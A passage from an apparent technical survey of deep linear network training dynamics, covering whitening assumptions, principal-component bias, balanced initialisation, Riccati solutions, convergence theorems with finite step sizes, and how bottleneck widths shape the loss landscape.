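They describe the second score as two orders of magnitude smaller than the first. In their results, the factor is about 25 for MNIST, 23 for CIFAR-10 and only 4 for ImageNet, and these ratios are rough because the two scores are normalised differently. Still, none of the three data sets is anywhere near white, and MNIST and CIFAR-10 come fairly close to having shared eigenvectors. Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, object that sharing eigenvectors ties the input covariance to the class labels, and that most data sets have no such tie.

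A small departure from the assumption also does not guarantee a small error in the predicted path. If the part of Σxx that violates the assumption has size ε, Gidel and colleagues prove that the weights differ from the explicit solution by at most ε·exp(ct²), where c is a constant. This bound grows extremely fast, and training from small weights takes a long time, so to prove that the modes still appear one after another, they let ε shrink along with the starting weights. For starting weights of 10⁻⁶, their condition requires ε to be below 10⁻⁴⁰. In practice the theorem covers exact sharing and almost nothing else. The scores for MNIST and CIFAR-10 therefore make the result plausible for real images, but the proof does not cover them.

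### When the eigenvectors differ

The simplest case without shared eigenvectors has a single output, y = βᵀx, where β is the target vector. Then Σyx = βᵀΣxx, and there is only one mode, whose input direction v1 is that of Σxxβ. As long as the weights are tiny, the product W2W1 hardly matters and the first layer obeys

τ dW1/dt ≈ W2ᵀβᵀΣxx.

The first layer therefore grows along Σxxβ. The trained network must compute βᵀx, so its first layer has to end up along β. These directions coincide if β is an eigenvector of Σxx, as it always is for white inputs. Otherwise the first layer starts growing in the wrong direction and has to rotate towards β. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) described this early alignment and showed that the weights must later realign, but did not solve for how the weights move during the realignment.

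*The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) works out the turn for one family of covariances,

Σxx = σ²(I + ρμμᵀ).

The inputs have variance σ² in every direction except the spike μ, where the variance is (1 + ρ)σ². The spike μ and the target β both have length one, and their inner product A measures how well they align. The analysis assumes two weight matrices, gradient flow, small random starting weights, a hidden layer at least as wide as the input, and unlimited samples.

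Three steps reduce the training of the whole network to two numbers. All input directions perpendicular to both Σxxβ and β drop out, because the weights along them never grow beyond their small initial size. The remaining weights then line up with a single direction in the hidden layer, so one number is enough for each remaining input direction. Let w1 be the first layer's weight along v1, and w2 its weight along v2, the direction perpendicular to v1 in the plane of Σxxβ and β. Finally, the conservation law for adjacent layers fixes the size of the second layer at √(w1² + w2²), up to a small error. The result is

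τ dw1/dt = s√(w1² + w2²) − (λ1w1 − νw2)(w1² + w2²)

τ dw2/dt = (νw1 − λ2w2)(w1² + w2²),

where s is the length of Σxxβ, λ1 and λ2 are the input variances along v1 and v2, and ν is the strength of the coupling between these two directions. The paper proves that the error of these two equations stays proportional to the size of the starting weights throughout training.

In the early phase, w2 is negligible and w1 follows an S-shaped curve much like that of a mode on white inputs, but it levels off at √(s/λ1), which is not its final value. By then w1 is large enough for the term νw1 to drive w2, and the later phase begins. The network turns towards β at a speed that depends mainly on λ2. If there is no spike, or if the spike is parallel or perpendicular to the target, ν is zero and the later phase never happens. These are exactly the cases in which β is an eigenvector of Σxx.

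The paper's main example uses σ² = 1, a spike of size ρ = 20 and an alignment of A = 0.3. Here Σxxβ = β + 6μ, so the spike dominates the first direction the network learns, which lies about 9 degrees from the spike and 64 degrees from the target. Even so, most of the improvement in the loss comes early. If w1 levelled off before w2 moved at all, the network would already account for 71 per cent of the output variance. By the paper's formulas, the early phase lasts about 1.7τ for starting weights of scale 10⁻⁵, and w2 takes at most 4.2τ to get within 5 per cent of its final value. In a simulation with 30 inputs, 50 hidden units and 10,000 samples, the weights closely followed the two-variable path.

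On whitened inputs, the same task would produce a single S-shaped curve with no turn, so in this case a theory that assumes whitened inputs omits a phase of training.

### A kernel argument that needs white inputs

The turn also undermines an argument about the neural tangent kernel. Atanasov and colleagues asked whether a network trained in the rich regime can still end up as a kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new input as a weighted sum of the kernel's values between that input and each training input. It is easy to show that a lazily trained network does, since its kernel stays fixed.

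For white inputs and a single output, Atanasov and colleagues find that the argument still holds because of the timing. In a two-layer linear network, the hidden layer aligns with β after a time of order τ/s, but the loss starts to fall only after about (τ/s) ln(s/σ²), where σ² now stands for the variance of the starting weights. If the starting weights are small enough, the kernel takes its final shape before the loss falls noticeably, and from then on only its overall size changes. They call this silent alignment, and show that the trained network then matches a kernel regression with its final kernel.

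If the input variances differ, the first layer is still rotating while the loss falls, so the kernel keeps changing shape and the argument fails. A linear network still ends at the same kernel regression, but a nonlinear one need not. To test this, Atanasov and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, whitening the images to different degrees by raising every eigenvalue of Σxx to a power between 0 and 1. The closer the data were to white, the better the final kernel reproduced the network's predictions. Even without whitening, the final kernel did much better than the initial one.

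### Principal-component bias

All of these results concern small starting weights. In a wide network with weights of ordinary size, the input covariance plays a more direct role. Hacohen and Weinshall study deep linear networks of any depth whose hidden layers are all very wide and whose random starting weights have a variance of about one over the width. In this setting the products of the weight matrices that multiply the gradient stay close to the identity matrix, at least early in training. The end-to-end matrix then behaves like a single-layer model with L times the learning rate η. Along an eigenvector of Σxx with variance λ, each step multiplies the remaining error by

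1 − ηLλ.

The labels do not appear in this factor. The network learns faster along principal components of the data (eigenvectors of Σxx) with larger variance, a pattern that Hacohen and Weinshall call principal-component bias. They also prove that each component's convergence still depends on its own variance later in training, when the simple formula no longer holds.

This can contradict the order of learning from small weights. Suppose modes A and B have input variances 4 and 1 as before, but true weights 1 and 10. A two-layer network starting from u = 10⁻⁶ learns B first, with half-times of 0.8τ for B and 1.7τ for A. In the wide network, the error along A shrinks four times as fast as the error along B, regardless of the true weights, so it learns A first. This difference in the role of input variance cannot be seen with white inputs. All components of a wide network then converge at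 the same rate, and any order that remains in a network with small starting weights must come from Φ.

Hacohen and Weinshall trained ten five-layer linear networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 input values. They used a standard random initialisation and cross-entropy loss, so several assumptions of their proof did not hold. The weights along the larger principal components still approached their best values sooner, and the ten networks also agreed on them sooner. When they whitened the images, these differences between directions disappeared.

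They found traces of the same bias in nonlinear convolutional networks (the standard design for images). For each image of a cat or a dog, they counted how many principal components a linear classifier needs to label it correctly, and compared this with how early 100 convolutional networks learned to do so. The correlation was −0.93, so the networks tended to learn an image earlier if it needed fewer components. Whitening made the order of learning less consistent across networks, but some consistency remained. The input covariance therefore explains only part of the shared order.

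### Whitening and generalisation

Since input variance affects the path of training, it can also affect how well the result works on new data. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* gives an exact formula for the spiked covariance when there are fewer samples than input dimensions. As both numbers grow with a fixed ratio γ = d0/n above 1, the average squared error on new data approaches

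σ²(1 − 1/γ)[1 − A²(1 − (1 + ρ)/(1 + ρ/γ)²)].

The derivation uses the fact that training from small weights ends at the smallest weight vector that fits the samples. Dividing the error by the output variance, σ²(1 + ρA²), makes different tasks comparable. With three times as many dimensions as samples, a network trained on inputs without a spike misses 67 per cent of the output variance. A spike of size 20 reduces this to 22 per cent at an alignment of 0.3, and to about 1 per cent if the spike points exactly along the target. A spike perpendicular to the target makes no difference. Simulations with 3,000 inputs agreed closely with the formula. (A single-layer model that starts from zero ends at the same weight vector, so this benefit comes from the data and not from depth.)

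A common defence of the white-input assumption is that whitening is a real preprocessing step, so a theorist who assumes white data is only assuming that somebody has whitened it. Machine learning practitioners have long whitened data because it usually speeds up training. However, Wadia and colleagues showed that whitening can reduce or even prevent generalization.

Their argument applies to any model that begins with a fully connected layer whose random starting weights favour no direction, whatever the rest of the architecture and whatever the loss. If the columns of a matrix X are the training inputs, the first layer computes Z = W1X. A step of gradient descent changes Z by

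−η(∂L/∂Z)XᵀX,

where L here stands for the loss. The inputs enter only through XᵀX, the table of inner products between samples. Predictions for new inputs likewise depend only on inner products, including those between the new inputs and the training inputs. Anything that whitening removes from these tables is lost to the model.

With no more samples than dimensions, whitening cannot make Σxx the identity, but it can still set all of its nonzero eigenvalues to 1. XᵀX then becomes the identity matrix, up to a constant factor. If the whitening uses the training and test inputs together, every test input is perpendicular to every training input. The model's predictions for test inputs then contain no information about the correct labels, so test accuracy is at chance level. If the whitening uses only the training inputs, the model can still interpolate between them, but it can use no other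 information about the inputs.

Whitening loses less information when there are more samples than dimensions. For 1,000 samples in 100 dimensions, Wadia and colleagues prove that 95,050 numbers are enough to capture everything about the original inputs that can affect the predictions, and that 90,000 are enough after whitening. The difference, 5,050, is the number of independent entries in a 100 × 100 covariance matrix. It doesn't grow with the number of samples, so they expect whitening to do little harm when samples far outnumber dimensions.

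In their experiments, linear models and three-layer networks did perform at chance level when the data set was smaller than the input dimension and the whitening included the test inputs. Whitening with the training inputs alone also gave worse results than no whitening. For three-layer networks on CIFAR-10, a gap of 20 per cent remained at the largest data set size, with about ten times as many samples as dimensions, so the gap was more persistent than the count of lost numbers might suggest. Convolutional networks also did worse on whitened data, although their first layer does not meet the conditions of the theorem. Whitening did speed up training on large data sets, where the three-layer networks needed about a hundredth as many passes through the data to reach the same training accuracy.

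Whitening can hurt a linear model even when there are more samples than dimensions, although it leaves the best fit unchanged. Wadia and colleagues explain this by early stopping, the common practice of ending training when the error on separate validation data is lowest. Suppose a single-layer model starts from zero and its inputs have a useful direction with variance 4 and a noisy one with variance 0.01. After a time τ, the model has learned 98 per cent of its final weight in the useful direction and only 1 per cent in the noisy one. With whitened inputs, both figures are 63 per cent, so no stopping time captures the signal without the noise. Whitening would help if the noise were in the high-variance direction instead. The harm therefore depends on large principal components carrying the signal, which Hacohen and Weinshall describe as a common assumption about natural images.

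If real data are whitened to fit the theory, the equations correctly describe training on the whitened data, but the network may learn in a different order and generalise worse than the one people wanted to understand. This objection is weaker if samples are plentiful and training runs to completion. Wadia and colleagues also think a milder, regularised form of whitening may avoid much of the damage. They note that machine learning has largely replaced whitening with batch normalisation, which is at most a partial form of whitening.

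Saxe and colleagues defend the assumption differently in their work on semantic development. Their inputs represent whole items, such as a canary or a rose, rather than pixels. They suggest thinking of these inputs as the output of an image-recognition network, or as signals to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory whose early stages seem to make similar patterns more distinct. With one input unit per item and all items equally common, the inputs are white up to a constant factor, which does not affect the separation into modes. This is a reasonable choice for studying how a learner acquires relationships that the items' appearance does not reveal, but it does not show that the internal signals of a trained network are white in general. Wadia and colleagues gave their linear models signals from a convolutional network, though an untrained one, and whitening those signals changed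 the results, so they were not already white.

Changing the starting weights does not remove the need for whitened inputs. The matrix Riccati solutions use balanced starting weights instead of the aligned ones in the 2013 paper, but they still require whitened inputs.

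## Starting weights and step size

Papers on deep linear networks place four different conditions on the starting weights, and it is easy to mistake one for another. In a network with two weight matrices, aligned weights line up with the task's modes from the start, as the 2013 solution requires. Small weights only need to be small compared with the strengths the network has to learn. Balanced weights satisfy W2ᵀW2 = W1W1ᵀ, which compares the layers with each other and ignores the task. λ-balanced weights satisfy

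W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ = λI

for some number λ, which has nothing to do with the input variances that had the same letter in the discussion of whitening. Balanced weights are the case λ = 0, and a positive λ means a larger second layer.

The table applies the four conditions to a task with Σyx = diag(2, 1), the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. Its modes are the coordinate axes.

| Starting weights | Aligned | Small | Balanced | λ-balanced |
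|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 = W2 = 5I | yes | no | yes | λ = 0 |
| W1 = 0.001·I, W2 = 0.001 × a 45° rotation | no | yes | yes | λ = 0 |
| W1 = 0, W2 = 3I | yes | no | no | λ = 9 |
| W1 = diag(1, 2), W2 = diag(3, 1) | yes | no | no | no |
| Independent Gaussian entries, standard deviation 0.001 | no | yes | off by about 10⁻⁶ | off by about 10⁻⁶ |

The Gaussian weights in the last row are balanced only in an absolute sense, because at the start the imbalance is about as large as W1W1ᵀ itself. The imbalance becomes negligible once the weights have grown to order 1, because it does not grow with them under gradient flow.

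### The conserved balance

To prove this, write E for Σyx − W2W1Σxx, so that the training equations become τ dW1/dt = W2ᵀE and τ dW2/dt = EW1ᵀ. Multiply the equation for W1 by W1ᵀ on the right and the equation for W2 by W2ᵀ on the left. Both now have the same right-hand side:

τ (dW1/dt)W1ᵀ = W2ᵀEW1ᵀ = τ W2ᵀ(dW2/dt).

Adding the transpose to each side gives the rate of change of W1W1ᵀ on the left and of W2ᵀW2 on the right. These are equal, so W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ stays constant. The same steps apply to every pair of adjacent layers in a deeper network.

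With finite steps, the cancellation is incomplete. If D is the difference W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ, one step of gradient descent changes it to

D + η²(W1EᵀEW1ᵀ − W2ᵀEEᵀW2).

The terms proportional to η cancel, and those proportional to η² remain. Each unit of training time takes about 1/η steps, so the total drift over a fixed training time is proportional to η.

If each layer has one weight, each step multiplies the imbalance D by 1 − η²e², where η is the step size and e is the current error, so moderate steps shrink the imbalance. With matrices, a step can also create imbalance. For example, if both layers start as the 2 × 2 identity and the target has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the first step changes D from zero to diag(−η², η²).

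### The matrix Riccati solutions

Fukumizu's 1998 solution uses balance to remove the awkward cubic term from the training equations. Stack W1ᵀ on top of W2 to form a tall matrix Q. The product QQᵀ then contains the end-to-end matrix W2W1, its transpose, and the matrices W1ᵀW1 and W2W2ᵀ, which describe the hidden representations. On whitened inputs, the cubic term in the equation for W1ᵀ is W1ᵀW2ᵀW2. For balanced weights, W2ᵀW2 is exactly half of QᵀQ, and making this substitution in both equations gives

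τ d(QQᵀ)/dt = F·QQᵀ + QQᵀ·F − (QQᵀ)²,

where F has Σyx in its lower left block, the transpose of Σyx in its upper right block, and zeros elsewhere. This is a matrix Riccati equation, the matrix relative of the logistic equation. Its solution from a starting value Q0 is

QQᵀ(t) = e^(Ft/τ) Q0 M(t)⁻¹ Q0ᵀ e^(Ft/τ), with M(t) = I + ½Q0ᵀF⁻¹(e^(2Ft/τ) − I)Q0.

With one weight per layer and a = b, this reduces to the S-shaped formula. But the Riccati solution does not require alignment, so it also describes how the modes interfere with each other before they separate.

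Two later papers relaxed its conditions: *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (Braun, Dominé and colleagues) and *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024). The first column follows the account in *Exact learning dynamics*, the earlier paper.

| | Fukumizu | Braun and colleagues | Dominé and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | white | white | white |
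| Input and output dimensions | equal | any | any |
| Starting balance | λ = 0 | λ = 0 | any λ |
| Starting end-to-end matrix | full rank | full rank and not opposed to the task | no condition |
| Hidden width | at least the smaller of input and output | at least the smaller | exactly the smaller |

Braun and colleagues also rewrote the solution using only decaying exponentials, which makes it numerically stable. For a nonzero λ, Dominé and colleagues add −λ/2 and λ/2 to the diagonal blocks of F, and the equation keeps its form. Their assumption about the hidden width is not strictly weaker than that of earlier work, although they describe their assumptions that way.

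The condition that the starting weights must not oppose the task rules out starts from which training can get stuck. Suppose a network has two layers with one weight each, a = b = 1, and the target for ab is −1. The two weights shrink together and stop at zero, which is a saddle point. If b² − a² = λ is not zero, the weights follow a hyperbola that misses the origin, so they pass around the saddle and reach the target. Dominé and colleagues show that this is why a linear network can relearn a reversed task when λ is nonzero, and in theory cannot when λ = 0.

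Braun and colleagues also used their solution to explain why small weights behave almost as if they were aligned. For balanced weights of the form W1 = AVᵀ and W2 = UAᵀ, the off-diagonal entries of AᵀA measure the coupling between modes. If two modes have strengths 2 and 1, and the coupling starts at half the size of the diagonal entries, the solution gives a peak coupling of 0.13 when the diagonal entries start at 0.01, but only 0.015 when they start at 10⁻⁶. With smaller starting weights, interference between the modes therefore matters less by the time they are large enough to affect the loss.

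### How λ moves a network between rich and lazy training

For aligned weights, the effect of λ fits into one equation. The product u = ab grows at the rate (a² + b²)(s − u)/τ, and (a² + b²)² equals (b² − a²)² + 4a²b², so

du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²)·(s − u)/τ.

At λ = 0 this is the logistic equation. When λ is large, the square root is almost constant, which gives the same exponential curve as the earlier example with a = 10 and b = 0. Dominé and colleagues prove both limits. The table shows intermediate values of λ, for modes that start from u = 10⁻⁶.

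| λ | Strength 2 reaches half | Strength 1 reaches half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6τ | 6.9τ |
| 0.01 | 1.7τ | 3.0τ |
| 1 | 0.48τ | 0.60τ |
| 10 | 0.069τ | 0.069τ |

Even an imbalance of 0.01 halves the learning times, because it keeps the network away from the saddle at zero. The staircase therefore depends on small, nearly balanced weights.

The final weights also depend on λ, with a² = √(s² + λ²/4) − λ/2 and b² = √(s² + λ²/4) + λ/2. When λ = 0, both equal s, so each layer reflects the task. When λ = 10 and the strengths are 2 and 1, b² is 10.4 and 10.1, so the large second layer barely distinguishes the modes, while a² is 0.39 and 0.10. The neural tangent kernel is a sum of contributions from each layer, and the large, almost unchanged layer dominates it. Training is therefore lazy by that measure, although the small layer has learned the structure of the task. Dominé and colleagues call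 this a semi-structured lazy regime. In their simulations, this regime helped networks with a positive λ extend a new property from one item to related items, which networks with a negative λ did not do.

The absolute size of the weights has a separate effect. Networks with large balanced weights also learn exponentially fast, but Braun and colleagues prove that they finish with the same task-specific representations as networks with small ones. In the one-weight case with s = 1, a and b both fall from 5 to 1, which is too large a change for lazy training, so fast exponential learning does not prove that training is lazy. Networks with large independent random weights learn just as fast, but their final representations do not reflect the task.

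The sign of λ matters when the input and output dimensions differ. In a network that narrows from input to output, a large positive λ makes the first layer small, and the layer can fit any target with slight changes. A large negative λ makes the first layer large, and its few hidden directions usually miss part of what is needed for the task. Dominé and colleagues find that such a network starts out lazy, fits the target as closely as it can, and only then rotates its first layer, which they call delayed rich training. In a network that widens towards the output, the signs are reversed.

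### Are random weights λ-balanced?

Nobody chooses weights to be λ-balanced in practice, but Dominé and colleagues argue that common random starting weights come close in large networks. Each diagonal entry of W2ᵀW2 is a sum of d2 squared weights, and each off-diagonal entry is a sum of products that average to zero. The same reasoning applies to W1W1ᵀ, with sums of d0 terms. If the weights of the two layers have variances σ1² and σ2², the expected difference is

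(d2σ2² − d0σ1²)I.

LeCun initialisation, a common choice, sets the variance of each layer's starting weights to one over the number of the layer's inputs, which gives λ = d2/d1 − 1. As all the widths grow in fixed proportion, the variance of every entry of the difference tends to zero. In the paper's example, with widths of 160, 80 and 120, λ is 0.5 and the off-diagonal entries have a standard deviation of 0.16.

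This argument applies to each entry separately, but the number of entries also grows. The exact solution requires the whole matrix to equal λI, so its eigenvalues must all be close to λ. Under LeCun initialisation, their typical distance from λ is about √(d2/d1 + d1/d0), which is 1.4 in the example and doesn't shrink as the network grows. The distance is small only if each layer is much narrower than the one before it. Random weights in a wide network therefore look λ-balanced on a plot of the matrix entries, but in general the λ-balanced solution does not describe them exactly, even in the limit.

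### A convergence theorem for finite steps

Exact solutions describe gradient flow. In *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018) show that gradient descent with finite steps reaches the best fit under certain conditions. They replace exact balance with approximate balance and add a condition on the starting loss. Their theorem covers squared loss on whitened inputs, any depth L, and hidden layers at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output. Let Φ be the target matrix, W the end-to-end matrix, and ‖·‖ the square root of the sum of squared entries. The theorem has three conditions.

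The end-to-end matrix must start with a deficiency margin c > 0, which means that

‖W − Φ‖ ≤ σmin(Φ) − c,

where σmin(Φ) is the smallest singular value of Φ. Every pair of adjacent layers must start approximately balanced:

‖W(j+1)ᵀW(j+1) − WjWjᵀ‖ ≤ c² / (256 L³ ‖Φ‖^(2(L−1)/L)).

And the learning rate must satisfy

η ≤ c^((4L−2)/L) / (6144 L³ ‖Φ‖^((6L−4)/L)).

Then the excess loss ½‖W − Φ‖² is at most ε after any number of steps T with

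T ≥ ln(starting excess loss/ε) / (η c^(2(L−1)/L)).

The margin matters because any matrix that lacks full rank is at least σmin(Φ) away from Φ. If W starts within σmin(Φ) − c of Φ and the loss only falls, the smallest singular value of W stays at least c. Balance spreads this singular value evenly over the layers, so no layer can make the gradient vanish. Each step therefore multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − ηc^(2(L−1)/L). The rest of the proof shows that, with finite steps, the imbalance stays within twice the permitted amount.

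Arora and colleagues give an example of failure for each condition on the starting weights. To violate balance, they make some layers very large and the others very small. For instance, if a = 100, b = 0.008, the target is 1 and η = 0.1, the product starts at 0.8, which has a good margin, but jumps to 201 after one step and to about −120,000 after two. A smaller learning rate would make this start converge, but for any fixed learning rate there is a more lopsided start that diverges. Gradient flow would converge quickly from all of these starts, so balance is necessary in this example only because the steps are finite.

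The counterexample for the margin starts every layer of a network of even depth at the identity matrix and uses a symmetric target with a negative eigenvalue. All the layers remain equal and symmetric, so their product never has a negative eigenvalue and the loss cannot reach its minimum. The same failure occurs when a = b = 1 and the target is −1, and smaller steps do not prevent it. Unlike the failure from the lopsided start, it also occurs under gradient flow, though with two layers a slight imbalance is enough to avoid it.

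These examples prove that the conditions cannot simply be dropped, but training often succeeds without them. For Φ = diag(2, 1), weights near zero are at a distance of 2.24 from the target, whereas the margin requires a distance below 1. The theorem therefore does not cover the small starting weights that produce the staircase, although simulations that start from them converge.

### Independent Gaussian weights

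The weights in every layer usually start as independent Gaussian numbers. If the standard deviation is small, they are very likely to be approximately balanced. If there is only one output, they also have a positive margin with a probability close to one half, because about half of all tiny vectors point to the target's side and are therefore closer to the target than zero is. But the margin is also tiny, so the guaranteed convergence time is very long. Arora and colleagues left open how likely both conditions are to hold together, and whether gradient descent converges efficiently from such weights.

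Later work has answered parts of the question. *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2019) proves that sufficiently wide networks converge in polynomial time, while Shamir showed earlier that some narrow ones take time exponential in their depth. According to *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (Hu, Xiao and Pennington, 2020), the width needed grows in proportion to depth if the starting weights are Gaussian, but does not depend on depth if each layer starts as a random orthogonal matrix.

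Zhang and Peyré (2026) prove in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* that networks with two weight matrices converge at an explicit rate, without assuming balanced weights or whitened data. The case of one input and one output shows why. Let p be the average squared input weight over the hidden units, q the average squared output weight, and r the average product of the two, which is the network's end-to-end weight. Gradient flow conserves pq − r². This quantity is always zero with a single hidden unit but positive with many random units, so p and q cannot both vanish and the network cannot stall at the saddle. The proof covers Gaussian starting weights when the hidden width exceeds a constant times the combined input and output dimensions, and it extends to finite step sizes below an explicit limit.

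Convergence is harder to prove for deeper networks of ordinary width. In *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization under Random Initialization*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2025) prove polynomial-time convergence for four square layers with small Gaussian starting weights. They assume that all the singular values of the target are equal, and they add a loss term that penalises imbalance. Convergence has high probability with complex-valued weights, but the guarantee covers only about half of all starts with real weights. Under exactly balanced gradient flow, the determinant of the end-to-end matrix cannot change sign, and random real weights give it the wrong sign half the time.

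The question is therefore settled for two-layer networks and very wide networks, but not for deep networks of ordinary width trained on the plain loss. Zhang and Peyré extend their argument to deep linear networks with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, but the extension requires a certain bound to hold throughout training.

### How large can the steps be?

The constants in the theorem of Arora and colleagues are very conservative. For three layers, one output, a target of norm 1 and a margin of 0.5, the theorem requires adjacent layers to differ by at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ and the learning rate to be below about 6 × 10⁻⁷. It then guarantees a thousandfold reduction in the loss only after about 29 million steps. If each layer starts as a single weight of 0.794, the product is 0.5 and all the conditions on the starting weights hold. Gradient descent with a learning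 rate of 0.1 then reduces the loss a thousandfold in 14 steps.

The paper's experiments show a similar gap. Arora and colleagues trained three-layer linear networks with hidden widths of 32 on gas-sensor data with 128 features, one output and a target of norm 1. They tried learning rates between 10⁻⁴ and 1, all far above the theorem's limit. For a suitable range of Gaussian starting weights, the networks came within 10⁻⁵ of the lowest loss in at most a few hundred steps. With eight layers, this range was very narrow. It widened again when they drew a random end-to-end matrix and divided it evenly among the layers, so that the layers were exactly balanced.

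The practical limit on step size comes from the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. Near a minimum, gradient descent with step size η is stable only if the sharpness is below 2/η. Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* that the flattest minimum is the balanced one, with sharpness Ls^(2−2/L), where L is the number of layers and s is the strength of the strongest mode. For three layers and s = 1 the sharpness is 3, so steps of up to ⅔ can be stable, which is about a million times the limit in the theorem.

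Gradient flow becomes a less accurate model of gradient descent well before that point. In *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow*, Beneventano and Woodworth (2025) study two-layer networks with one input, one output and any number of hidden units. Each step multiplies a unit's imbalance, a² − b², by 1 − η²e², as in the one-weight case. With a target of 1 and a start at a = 3 and b = 0, gradient flow keeps the imbalance at 9. Gradient descent lowers it over training by about 0.4 per cent with a learning rate of 0.05, and by about 10 per cent with a rate of 0.2. Both runs end up computing the same function, but the larger steps lead to a flatter minimum. Beneventano and Woodworth prove that gradient descent still converges exponentially for learning rates up to about 2 divided by the sharpness. They also find a trade-off, since slower convergence leaves more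 time for the imbalance to shrink, and a smaller imbalance slows convergence.

In ordinary networks, the sharpness often rises during training until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there while the loss fluctuates but falls in the long run. Researchers call this the edge of stability. Ghosh and colleagues ask what happens to a linear network when η exceeds 2 over the sharpness of even the flattest minimum. Within a certain range of learning rates, the network's strongest modes alternate between a value below their target and one above it without diverging, and the imbalance that gradient flow would conserve decays to zero. Larger learning rates produce cycles of four and eight values, then chaos, and finally divergence.

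The theory also predicts which modes oscillate. In a three-layer network, modes of strengths 10, 9.5 and 9 should start to oscillate at learning rates above 0.031, 0.033 and 0.036 respectively. Ghosh and colleagues saw modes begin to oscillate in this order in experiments with 50 × 50 matrices. Their analysis assumes aligned singular vectors and describes only the pattern that training settles into.

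*Global Stability and Loss Convergence in Matrix Factorization* (2026) proves that, for a class of losses that includes cross-entropy, a single limit on the learning rate ensures that the loss converges from any starting weights. No such limit exists for squared loss, as the lopsided starting weights of Arora and colleagues show.

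## Conditions on finite layer widths

The rank of a product of matrices is at most the rank of each factor. The rank of the end-to-end matrix is therefore at most the smallest of the widths d0 to dL. If a network has 100 inputs, 10 outputs and 3 hidden units, all its outputs lie in a three-dimensional subspace of the output space, however long it trains.

Theories of linear networks place three conditions on the hidden widths. The no-bottleneck condition requires every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output, so that the network can compute any linear map. The equal-width condition requires every hidden layer to have exactly that smaller width. The random-start condition requires hidden layers wide enough for gradient descent to succeed from ordinary random weights. For a network with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the first condition requires at least 10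 hidden units per layer, the second requires exactly 10, and the third often requires thousands under the published bounds. The convergence theorem of Arora and colleagues needs only the no-bottleneck condition because it restricts the starting weights in other ways.

### The best fit through a bottleneck

*Training Under Challenge* (2026) gives an exact formula for the lowest squared loss at any widths. Let s1, s2 and so on be the mode strengths on whitened inputs, in decreasing order, and let r be the smallest width in the network, including the input and output. The lowest loss is then

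(loss of the best unrestricted linear map) + ½(s(r+1)² + s(r+2)² + …).

The proof separates the error that no linear map can remove from the error caused by the limit on rank. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the closest matrix of rank r to a given matrix keeps only its r strongest modes. Any matrix of rank r factors through layers of width r or more, so only the width of the narrowest layer limits the best fit. For example, a network with widths 100, 3, 50 and 10 has the same best fit as one with widths 100, 3 and 10.

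Gradient descent might still get stuck before it reaches this best fit. In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik (1989) ruled out bad local minima for networks with two weight matrices, equal numbers of inputs and outputs, and a hidden layer no wider than either. They assumed that Σxx is invertible and that the mode strengths on whitened inputs are positive and all different, but the inputs need not be white.

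Their argument fixes one weight matrix, which makes the loss an ordinary least-squares problem in the other matrix, with an explicit solution. Substituting that solution shows that at every critical point (a point with zero gradient), the end-to-end matrix is the ordinary regression solution followed by a projection onto some of the modes' output directions. If the projection leaves out a strong mode and includes a weaker one, turning the weaker direction slightly towards the stronger one lowers the loss, so only the projection onto the strongest modes is a minimum.

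### The target diag(3, 1)

The smallest interesting case has white inputs, the target Φ = diag(3, 1) and one hidden unit. The first layer is a row aᵀ, the second is a column b, and the end-to-end matrix is baᵀ. The loss is ½‖baᵀ − Φ‖², and setting both gradients to zero gives

Φa = b‖a‖² and Φᵀb = a‖b‖².

Both equations hold if a and b are zero. Otherwise, combining them gives ΦᵀΦa = ‖a‖²‖b‖²a, so a is an eigenvector of ΦᵀΦ = diag(9, 1) and lies along one of the two axes. The network then computes one mode exactly and maps the other to zero. The table lists all the critical end-to-end matrices for one hidden unit and for two.

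| End-to-end matrix | Loss | One hidden unit | Two hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | saddle | saddle |
| diag(0, 1) | 4.5 | saddle | saddle |
| diag(3, 0) | 0.5 | global minimum | saddle |
| diag(3, 1) | 0 | out of reach | global minimum |

The point diag(0, 1) is a saddle because the loss falls as soon as the two layers rotate together from the second axis towards the first. If each layer has length one and the angle of rotation is θ, the loss is 4.5 − 2sin²θ.

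The matrix diag(3, 0) gives the lowest loss that a network with one hidden unit can reach. Adding a second hidden unit with small weights a and b changes the loss from ½ to ½(1 − ab)², so the same end-to-end matrix is now a saddle. A loss curve that has levelled off at 0.5 could therefore mean that a narrow network has reached its minimum loss or that a wider network's loss is about to fall.

Larger problems have many more saddles. With 10 modes and 3 hidden units, each choice of at most 3 modes gives a critical end-to-end matrix. There are 176 such matrices, and only one is the minimum.

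### More than two weight matrices

Baldi and Hornik stated without proof that the main features of this landscape also hold for networks with several hidden layers. In *Linear Learning*, Baldi gave a short argument for this. Baldi split the network at its narrowest layer and multiplied together the matrices on each side, which leaves a network with two weight matrices. By this argument, the local minima of the two networks correspond, but Baldi warned that their saddle points need not, because the gradients are very different.

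*Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) proved the conjecture for any depth and hidden widths, showing that every local minimum is a global minimum and every other critical point is a saddle. The theorem assumes that Σxx and Σyx have full rank, that there are at least as many inputs as outputs, and that the mode strengths on whitened inputs all differ. So under squared loss, a bottleneck raises the lowest possible loss but does not create bad local minima. For other convex losses, the known theorems restrict the widths.

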